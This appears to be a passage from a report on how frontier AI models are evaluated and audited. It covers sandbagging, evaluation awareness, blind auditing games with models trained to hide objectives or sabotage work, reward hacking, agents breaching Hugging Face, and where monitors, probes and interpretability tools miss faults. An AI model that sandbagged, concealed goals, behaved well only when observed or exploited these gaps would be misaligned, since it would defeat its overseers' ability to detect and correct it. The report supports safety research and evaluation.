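4. The model acts the same way when nobody is observing it.
5. The grader judged its responses correctly.
6. So the model will rarely cause serious harm in use.

Capability evaluations depend most on the assumption that the model uses its full ability during the test, and propensity evaluations on the assumption that it behaves the same way in deployment as in the test. Both also assume that the test inputs are representative and the grader is reliable. If any of these assumptions is false, running more tests of the same kind makes the result look more precise without making it more accurate.

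### Whether testers drew out the model's full ability

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge even if it knows every answer. Testers therefore often use a version without refusal training, give it good tools and many attempts, or fine-tune it on the task. In an early case, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the nonprofit evaluator METR began, examined OpenAI's GPT-4 before its launch. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes ARC's statement that a reliable judgement of GPT-4's risky capabilities would require experiments on the final version and fine-tuning by ARC itself.

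A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might have learned, for example, that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to restrictions or retraining. Fine-tuning on correct answers can partly check for this, because a model that already knows the material needs only a few examples to start answering correctly, while one that doesn't has to learn it. The relearning test on Zephyr worked the same way, although that model was not sandbagging. A tester who stopped at its near-chance score would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. For tasks people cannot do, though, testers may have no correct answers to train on.

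Developers sometimes avoid a full assessment by comparing a new model with one they have already assessed. Anthropic produced no new risk report for Opus 4.8 because, it said, the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Yet Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two tests related to chemical and biological weapons, one of which measured whether it could evade the screening of orders for synthetic DNA or similar material. Anthropic discounted both results and may have been right to, but a model that is weaker overall can still be better at a particular dangerous task, so the comparison has to hold for each task that matters.

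A model can also become more capable after the test, when users connect it to better tools. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the problem is growing because frontier systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

### Whether the model behaves the same when unobserved

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that someone is testing it. Researchers call it verbalised when the model mentions the test in its reasoning or answer.

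The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured how often Opus 4.8 wrote, unprompted, that it was being tested. The rate was 26.3% on a test of whether the model would sabotage work, and 1.2% on another, called the continuation evaluation. The rates for Opus 4.7 were 21.7% and 3.4%. These rates depend heavily on the test, and a low rate does not mean that the model cannot recognise one. When AISI asked Opus 4.8 to tell evaluations from real deployment data, it was right 79% of the time, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. The model may also recognise a test without writing that it has, and Anthropic found signs of this in the model's activations.

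Apollo Research and OpenAI published evidence in 2025 that a model's awareness of being tested can change its behaviour. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from a user, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning sometimes showed that it recognised an alignment test, and further experiments indicated that this recognition made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

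A simple formula gives the size of the possible error. If a model recognises a share a of its tests, misbehaves at rate f₁ when it recognises them and at rate f₂ when it doesn't, then:

measured rate = a × f₁ + (1 − a) × f₂

If a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, a measured misbehaviour rate of 1% implies that it misbehaves 5% of the time when it does not recognise a situation as a test.

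Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, creates a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users take it to measure. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations associated with evaluation awareness in Opus 4.8, it saw moderate increases in unprompted deception and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that awareness may make the model modestly more honest and thorough, but says the tendencies it found did not lead to more misaligned outward behaviour. That gives some reassurance about the tested situations. But if evaluation awareness makes the model more honest, its honesty scores overstate how honest it will be in ordinary use.

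More realistic tests would help. Opus 4.8 rated transcripts based on real sessions as more realistic than fully simulated ones, though less realistic than genuine sessions. But a test with real tools can reach real systems if its barriers fail or someone configures it wrongly. In 2026, tests at more than one AI company harmed outside organisations in this way. The best-known case was in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that a wave of admissions about similar behaviour followed.

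### Whether the grader is right

Modern evaluations produce more text than people can read, so developers use other models to grade it. Random grading errors have a limited effect. If a grader misses 40% of failures at random, the upper bound on the failure rate from 3,000 clean tests rises from 0.1% to about 0.17%. But if the grader misses every failure of a certain kind, no number of tests will reveal them.

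Shared blind spots are a particular worry with Opus 4.8 because Anthropic used related models to evaluate it. Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 were the investigators in Anthropic's automated audit, which ran about 2,600 sessions. Opus 4.7 also summarised training transcripts so that Anthropic could look for worrying behaviour, and it scored how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's written principles. Models from one family share much of their training, so they may overlook the same problems, and their agreement could show only that they are consistent with each other.

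Anthropic acknowledged that such judgements might inherit Opus 4.7's biases. It checked whether the grader gave better scores to work labelled as Claude's and concluded that this was not a large influence. The check would detect favouritism, but not mistakes that both models make. Outside testing addresses this concern better. AISI and Andon Labs, a company that tests how models run simulated businesses, also examined Opus 4.8, though their tests covered less ground than Anthropic's own. Andon Labs did not see the problematic behaviour that earlier models had shown in its simulation.

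Graders that read a model's reasoning can also judge only what the model writes. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 wrote about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Anthropic points out that the model is bad at following instructions about what to include in its reasoning, which suggests that it would struggle to deliberately keep a plan out of it. This is a fair point about deliberate concealment, but it does not cover reasoning that goes unwritten for other reasons.

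Human investigators can run into these problems too. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

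### Who runs the tests and what they can see

Developers have the most access to a model. They can fine-tune it, read its training data and inspect its activations, but they also want to release it. Government institutes have less at stake commercially and depend on developers for early access. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asks developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The government met leading developers in August to clear up confusion about its approach to frontier models, but according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), it is keeping the rules private.

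Outside evaluators began with informal pilots and have gradually obtained more information. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, it received internal documents and written answers to questions, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a 2026 risk report.

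In September 2026 Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, including evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match that access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced its first arrangements in October. OpenAI announced its own in November, on considerably different terms, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

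| Evaluator and developer | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Office space, company hardware and internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | Material for reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
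| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, for four months | OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to and can request redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce, a research lab, at OpenAI | Models and documents for finding gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations | OpenAI approves the material and researchers in advance |
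| Goodfire, an interpretability company, at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish findings |

Access determines which premises an evaluator can check. An evaluator who can only send prompts cannot fine-tune a model to rule out sandbagging, and one without training records cannot tell whether training rewarded deception. Staff can also point to problems that an outsider would not think to look for. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made this point in criticising OpenAI's programme and objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects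 to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of partners, but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

Control over publication also matters. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.

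Developers have reasons to restrict access. Their training details are commercially valuable, and an evaluator that holds them becomes a target for theft. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. Still, both companies choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that wants more work has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

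### What the accord and the new laws require

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It commits the companies to monitoring their models, having an internal team check the monitoring, bringing in an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and reporting to an independent committee of the board. The accord is not a law, and it names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the document is one page long and that Trump called the approach "self-policing".

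Illinois went further in July with SB 315. The law requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and assess the developer's internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law also includes rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing the auditor's report, and neither California nor New York required such audits when it passed.

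The Illinois audit mainly checks compliance. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor reports whether the developer complied with the section of the law on frontier AI frameworks, which are documents that set out how developers assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A favourable report would therefore show that a developer had a framework and followed it, but not that the framework's tests could detect a model that was sandbagging or behaving well only under observation.

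California passed two laws in September that regulate AI auditors, unlike the Illinois law, which requires developers to hire one. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how third-party organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The version of AB 1405 that CalMatters summarised before it passed allowed the state to investigate auditors for violations and remove them from the register, and banned auditors from punishing employees for whistleblowing.

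## Auditing a model for hidden behaviour

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has hidden or unintended goals or behaviours. Most safety tests measure how often a model shows a behaviour that developers already worry about. Auditors may not know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is, so they have to work out what to look for.

Audits are hard to evaluate because, when auditors find nothing wrong with a commercial model, nobody can check whether they missed something. Researchers therefore practise on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular fault. In a blind auditing game, one team trains the model and keeps the fault secret. Another team investigates the model and reports what it thinks the fault is, and the first team checks the answer.

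### A planted objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which the model had a hidden aim rather than a single bad habit. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents that described these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also began to exploit errors it had not been trained to exploit. Only what it had learned about reward models linked these behaviours, so the researchers concluded that it had acquired a general aim of getting high reward-model scores.

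At first the model readily admitted this aim. The researchers trained it to stop, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

Four teams with different levels of access then conducted an open-ended investigation of the model. Afterwards, they received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours that shared it. The three teams that had a representative sample of the training data succeeded, while the team without training data failed.

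The teams chatted with the model and listed its odd behaviours. They asked it to rate its own character, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also prefilled its answers with the start of a supposedly private note, and it sometimes continued by writing that it should avoid mentioning reward models. Teams made their breakthrough when they found the small part of the training data that described the reward-model errors, because they could then read the full list or ask the model for it.

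One researcher on the best-performing team found this data in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features that people can try to interpret. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which features became active. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text with a similar meaning worked equally well. The autoencoder was more useful when the starting point was an omelette recipe to which the model had added chocolate. A text search found only more recipes, but the active features included some about reward-model errors. Turning those features on and off confirmed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

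The game was easier than a real audit in one important way, because a real fault may not have a small set of documents that explains it. Anthropic also warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams' results. Even so, the result suggests outside auditors should ask for training data, which Apollo Research obtained in its arrangement with OpenAI.

### Games that include harmless models

Anthropic's teams examined only one model, which was faulty, so the game could not measure false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave their auditors five models, two that sandbagged on capability tests and three that were harmless. The sandbaggers did badly unless the prompt contained a password, so the researchers could verify that the capability was still there. The researchers could also give models harmless quirks, such as switching languages or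 overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

The auditors first had 160 person-hours to investigate without training the models. They classified one model correctly, missed a sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. Probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in activations, flagged one sandbagger but also reacted to the harmless quirks. In another 80 hours, with training allowed, the auditors identified the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

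Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training as a way to remove possible sandbagging before a test, whether or not anyone can detect it. They caution that a model with a password may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals.

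Auditors did much better against models that did not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lightweight version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless ones. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who then had two hours to judge the models classified all five correctly.

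The automated auditor's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, including explicit statements of intent, but it was hard to spot among thousands of transcripts in which even the harmless models often behaved erratically. Treutlein and colleagues think the automated audit would have succeeded on its own if it had compared the saboteurs with Anthropic's better-behaved commercial model. They did not train the saboteurs to conceal anything or to recognise tests, so the result gives little reassurance about models that do either.

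### Investigator agents

Human auditing games take a lot of labour, and a team cannot replay a game once it knows the answer. Researchers have so far addressed this by building investigator agents, which are language models with tools for questioning and examining another model. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one such agent found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models. It also found behaviour that nobody had planted, including Claude 4's tendency to drift into spiritual themes, called the "spiritual bliss" state.

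Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, uses one model to put the target through invented scenarios and another to score the transcripts. Developers include findings from such tools in their system cards, so audit quality affects what the public learns about a model. According to *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a key limitation is realism, because an auditor that builds a scenario from scratch can leave contradictions and other clues that the scenario is a test. The paper's method instead starts from a transcript of a real coding session.

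Another approach is to have the auditor criticise and revise its own messages before sending them. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that this raised one measure of realism from 10% to 26% for audits of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and that the model said less often that it was being tested. A large gap still remained between audits and ordinary use.

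### Comparing tools on 56 models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a benchmark large enough to compare auditing tools. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, subtle support for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways:

- Transcript distillation trains the model on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour. They used 3,000 such conversations and 3,000 ordinary ones.
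- Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains it on documents that treat a claim as true. They used 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model showed the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models confessed when asked. To prevent this, the researchers used an automated red team to extract confessions and had another model rewrite the answers without them. They then trained the models against confession in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used the rewritten answers as examples to imitate. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also used the original confessions as examples to avoid, and it made the models more secretive. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gave 56 models.

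The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and the researchers gave it one other tool at a time. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten predictions about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The agent ran 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
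|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Has the target continue varied pieces of raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Has the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Supplies varied openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without scaffolding | Leaves the agent to write each input itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
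| Petri transcripts | Provides 50 transcripts from an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a direction associated with honesty to the target's activations | 22.3% |

In the scaffolded versions, another model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once. All three methods take the target out of the assistant role in which it was trained to hide the behaviour, or at least prevent it from choosing how to begin an answer. The most successful tool, text completion, did especially well on models trained on documents, reaching 86.6% with SFT and 82.6% with KTO. Prompting such a model to write raw text may simply produce material like its training documents, so part of the tool's success probably comes from how the researchers planted the behaviour.

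White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest models. For models trained on documents, with SFT against confession, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with the five white-box tools. For models trained on demonstrations, with SFT, it was about 34% with or without the tools. For models with KTO, the average success rate was lower with the white-box tools than with chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points for those trained on documents and 3.8 for those trained on demonstrations.

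The model being audited mattered as much as the tool. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had been trained on demonstrations and with KTO. On the hardest group, 9 of 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Results also varied widely between behaviours. On one document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's activations. On models that flattered Anthropic researchers, none of the white-box tools helped. Scaffolded user sampling exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with SFT, because the target often claimed to work at Anthropic when writing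 as a user.

Honesty steering may have performed poorly because of how the researchers built the tool. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used a different steering method and new data for finding the honesty direction, and reports success rates of about 83% to 91% on the document-trained models, compared with about 35% to 39% for the original tool. This result does not cover models trained on demonstrations, which were harder to audit.

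Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried training models to describe their own planted behaviour. They fine-tuned many copies of one base model to have known behaviours, then trained a small set of additional weights that made each copy report its own. An auditor can then add the same weights to a new model with the same base. With this tool, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool in their comparison. The lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool.

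### Why useful evidence may not help the agent

Some tools produced good evidence in separate tests but did not help the agent find the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often underuse their tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could prefill the target's response, they often supplied words that the target would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helped because it produced many varied inputs without relying on the agent's judgement.

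A noisy tool can also distract an agent from a better approach. Agents that read Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents that could only chat with it, and half of them spent those questions on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agents investigated these false confessions. On the easiest models, Petri lowered the success rate by 5 points and honesty steering by 11.

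Recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than working out the behaviour from the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming, but the auditing agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for that kind of cheating. Petri summaries of another model plainly described its growing enthusiasm during conversations, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

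For now, a tool's ability to reveal useful information in a separate test is weak evidence that it will improve an audit. More capable agents may narrow this gap between test and audit performance, as Sheshadri and colleagues suggest.

### From planted faults to natural ones

These detection rates are useful for real audits only if planted faults resemble natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their narrow fine-tuning may leave traces that are easier to find than those left by behaviour that develops gradually during ordinary training. But a naturally misbehaving model might write its plans in its reasoning, where auditors could read them. Taylor and colleagues ruled out that kind of evidence by training sandbagging directly into their models.

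Planting a fault in a model can also have accidental side effects. Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of their models trained with KTO sometimes wrote an imaginary user's reply after their own. A bug had replaced some of the target answers in the training data with user messages. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments, so the success rates above come from the corrected models.

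Another problem is that the planted behaviour may be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, using the untrained Qwen3-14B as a control. Seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the control. Auditors may do a good job and still miss a behaviour that rarely occurs. However, the main AuditBench results use Llama models rather than Qwen ones, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that all their Llama models showed the planted behaviour more strongly than the original model.

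*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes three criteria for a valid model organism. It should show the planted behaviour when the trigger is present, keep the original model's knowledge and conversational ability, and otherwise produce outputs and activations similar to the original's. Most earlier work concentrated on the first criterion.

*Pando* (2026) is a suite of models for testing interpretability tools. The models make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden rule. In a re-examination of 80 of them, their conversational quality was 85.7% of the original model's, and their score for natural-looking reasoning was only 46.7%. One model had learned to give one-word answers so thoroughly that it gave no explanation even when asked, which deprived auditors of evidence they might get from a normal model. Retraining the models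 with direct preference optimisation significantly improved both scores.

Wang and colleagues then trained models to make demographically biased medical decisions and audited 163 of them. Models that kept more of their original abilities were not consistently easier or harder to audit. Among models with a racial bias, those that kept more medical knowledge tended to show more of the bias in their activations (a correlation of 0.49), but among models with a gender bias, those that kept more conversational ability tended to show less of it (−0.40). These correlations suggest that researchers cannot correct for unrealistic models by simply raising or lowering the detection rate, though they do not prove that damage to a model changes how easy it is to audit.

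The method used to train a behaviour into a model can greatly affect how easily an audit finds it, even when the behaviour is equally strong. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. An activation oracle led to the right answer 41.1% of the time on average. The average fell to 16.3% for models that learned the quirks by imitating the outputs of models that already had them. It was 10.8% when the researchers mixed the quirk into data from the model's original preference training, which is closer to how a developer might create a fault by accident.

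These models had only about 1 billion parameters, and none of the quirks was dangerous. Szablewski and colleagues also got their best results by comparing each faulty model with a version from before the quirk, which auditors of a frontier model may not have. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether tools that help find planted behaviours would help as much with natural ones. A success rate of 58.0% on AuditBench is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance of finding a natural fault, which could be much lower.

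### What a clean audit shows

If auditors did know their detection rate, they could calculate how much a clean audit should reassure them. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a fault of the relevant kind. Let d be the chance that the audit finds the fault if it exists, and f the chance that it raises a false alarm about a harmless model. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a fault after a clean audit is:

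p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose that 10% of models have a particular fault, and that an audit detects the fault in 58% of those models and raises no false alarms. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the fault and the audit misses 42 of them. It also clears the 900 models without the fault, so 42 of the 942 models with clean audits are faulty. A clean audit therefore roughly halves the risk, from 10% to about 4.5%. With a detection rate of 22.2%, the average on the hardest AuditBench models, the risk falls only to about 8%. To reduce it to 0.1%, the audit would have to detect about 99.1% of such faults.

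False alarms make a clean result less informative, because the audit clears fewer harmless models. If the audit finds 58% of faults but also flags 30% of harmless models, the risk after a clean result is about 6%. In the first phase of the sandbagging game, the only model the auditors cleared was a sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues say they had too few models to estimate error rates, but the example shows why a detection rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate.

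AuditBench cannot measure the false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. The agent always makes ten predictions, and a separate grader with the answer key decides whether any of them is right. In a real audit, someone would have to investigate all ten. The calculation above assumes that they do so and recognise the correct prediction.

If each audit independently had a 58% chance of finding a fault, three clean audits would lower the risk from 10% to about 0.8%. But AuditBench suggests that repeated audits often miss the same faults, since chat alone found some behaviours in almost every run and others in almost none. Adding a different method should therefore help more than repeating the same one, if the agent uses it well.

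### What happens after auditors find a fault

An audit can find a fault but does not repair it. After three teams correctly identified the objective in Anthropic's game, the model still had it. The developers would still have had to restrict the model's use, retrain it or change it in some other way.

A correct finding can make a fault easier to repair, for example by supplying the target that targeted latent adversarial training needs. But auditors may find only some of a fault's effects. Shenoy and colleagues tested their introspection adapter on a Llama version of the model from Anthropic's game. The adapter revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours but never the underlying aim of getting high reward-model scores. If developers trained the model to stop those 16 behaviours, the other 36 might remain, and a repeat of the same audit could find nothing even though the model still had the aim.

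## What interpretability can verify

An auditor who studies only how a model behaves can list many odd behaviours without learning what causes them. Interpretability examines the computation behind them, so it might show the cause directly. In 2023, Casper and colleagues hoped interpretability would also give people confidence in a model without necessarily having to test it at length.

### Finding faults, explaining them and trusting a model

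The most modest claim for interpretability is that it helps auditors find faults in a model. Researchers can test this by comparing auditors who have an interpretability tool with auditors who don't, giving both groups the same time and chance to question the model. The tool can be useful even if its output is sometimes wrong, because auditors can check a lead before acting on it.

A stronger claim is that interpretability explains faults that are already known. Many explanations can fit the same behaviour, so a plausible one may still be wrong. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) calls an explanation faithful if changing the components it identifies alters the behaviour as predicted and leaves unrelated behaviour intact.

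The most ambitious claim is that interpretability can justify trust in a model without extensive testing. That would require evidence that a tool would reveal a dangerous mechanism if the model had one. A record of finding faults is not enough, because a tool can find dozens and still miss most of them.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. To build one for deception, researchers collect honest and deceptive responses, record the activations h at one layer for each, and fit a weight for every number in h:

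P(deceptive) = σ(w · h + b)

The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, b shifts the total, and σ turns it into a probability, as it does in the reward model for RLHF. A fitted probe needs very little computation, so developers can run it on every response.

A probe detects only the property in its labels, so someone must suspect a fault before a probe can find it. Naseem (2026) also points out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* that an accurate probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might recover a loan applicant's postcode from the activations even if the postcode played no part in the model's decision. A probe can also learn something that merely accompanies the label, so it may detect length instead of deception if all the deceptive examples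 are long.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels and is meant to deal with superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping their representations. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts, so its value means little by itself.

Autoencoders convert an input into a code and then rebuild the input from the code. In a sparse autoencoder, the code is a long list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, most of which are zero. Each feature has a direction dᵢ, and adding up the active ones gives an approximation of the original activations:

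ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training minimises:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

This loss penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance between them. Because only a few features can be active at once, many of them match recognisable concepts, such as a place or a grammatical pattern.

This formula does not reward readable features, as Šekrst and Geld note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). A person or another model has to name each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most. Researchers test the name by checking how well it predicts when the feature will be active, but a name can pass this test by describing something that usually accompanies what the feature tracks. Looking only at the features also misses whatever part of h the autoencoder failed to rebuild.

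### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing follows how features combine to produce an answer. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It worked in three steps:

1. The researchers used a replacement model, called a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the original model but has readable features.
2. They worked out how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The resulting attribution graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the answer "Austin".
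3. They suppressed the Texas feature in the original model and substituted one for California. The model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is good evidence that the feature represents the state, because replacing a feature that represented something else would probably not have produced the capital of California. Causal tracing, which some researchers use to decide where to edit a fact, also relies on this kind of intervention.

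But the features belong to the replacement model, which might compute the same answers differently from the original model. Each graph also takes a lot of human effort and covers only one prompt, while people use commercial models billions of times a day.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses ordinary text as its code. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two modified copies of the model they want to study:

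- The verbaliser receives one activation vector h in the place where a word's embedding would normally go. It writes an explanation z, which consists of four or five short passages.
- The reconstructor contains only the layers up to the one that h came from. It takes z as input and produces a vector ĥ.

Training makes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² as small as possible. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a more accurate ĥ. The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

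FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation vector. A reconstructor that always output h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Anthropic's NLAs for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8, so their squared error was 20% to 40% of that of a reconstructor that always outputs h̄.

Unmodified copies of a model write nonsense when they receive an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. A KL penalty then kept the verbaliser's writing close to the style of these summaries. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases. If an explanation sounds like a description of thoughts, that is at least partly because the verbaliser learned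 from texts written to sound that way.

### Why accurate reconstruction does not make an explanation true

The reconstructor turns the verbaliser's explanation into a vector, and the explanation affects the verbaliser's reward only through that vector. A true explanation and a false one earn the same reward if they produce the same vector. Šekrst and Geld argue that a text can therefore contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly describing what the activation does.

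The reconstruction score can rise even as the verbaliser's text becomes garbled, which happened in some of Anthropic's early runs without the initial training on summaries. Later NLAs showed little sign of a private code, since paraphrasing their explanations or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, but readable explanations can still be false.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests whether reconstruction can be used to distinguish true explanations from false ones. Using one released natural language autoencoder (NLA), it compares how closely the vectors produced from different explanations match the real activation. The NLA's own explanation gave a closer match than explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When a single claim in an explanation was changed to make it false, the original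 gave a closer match than the altered version only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

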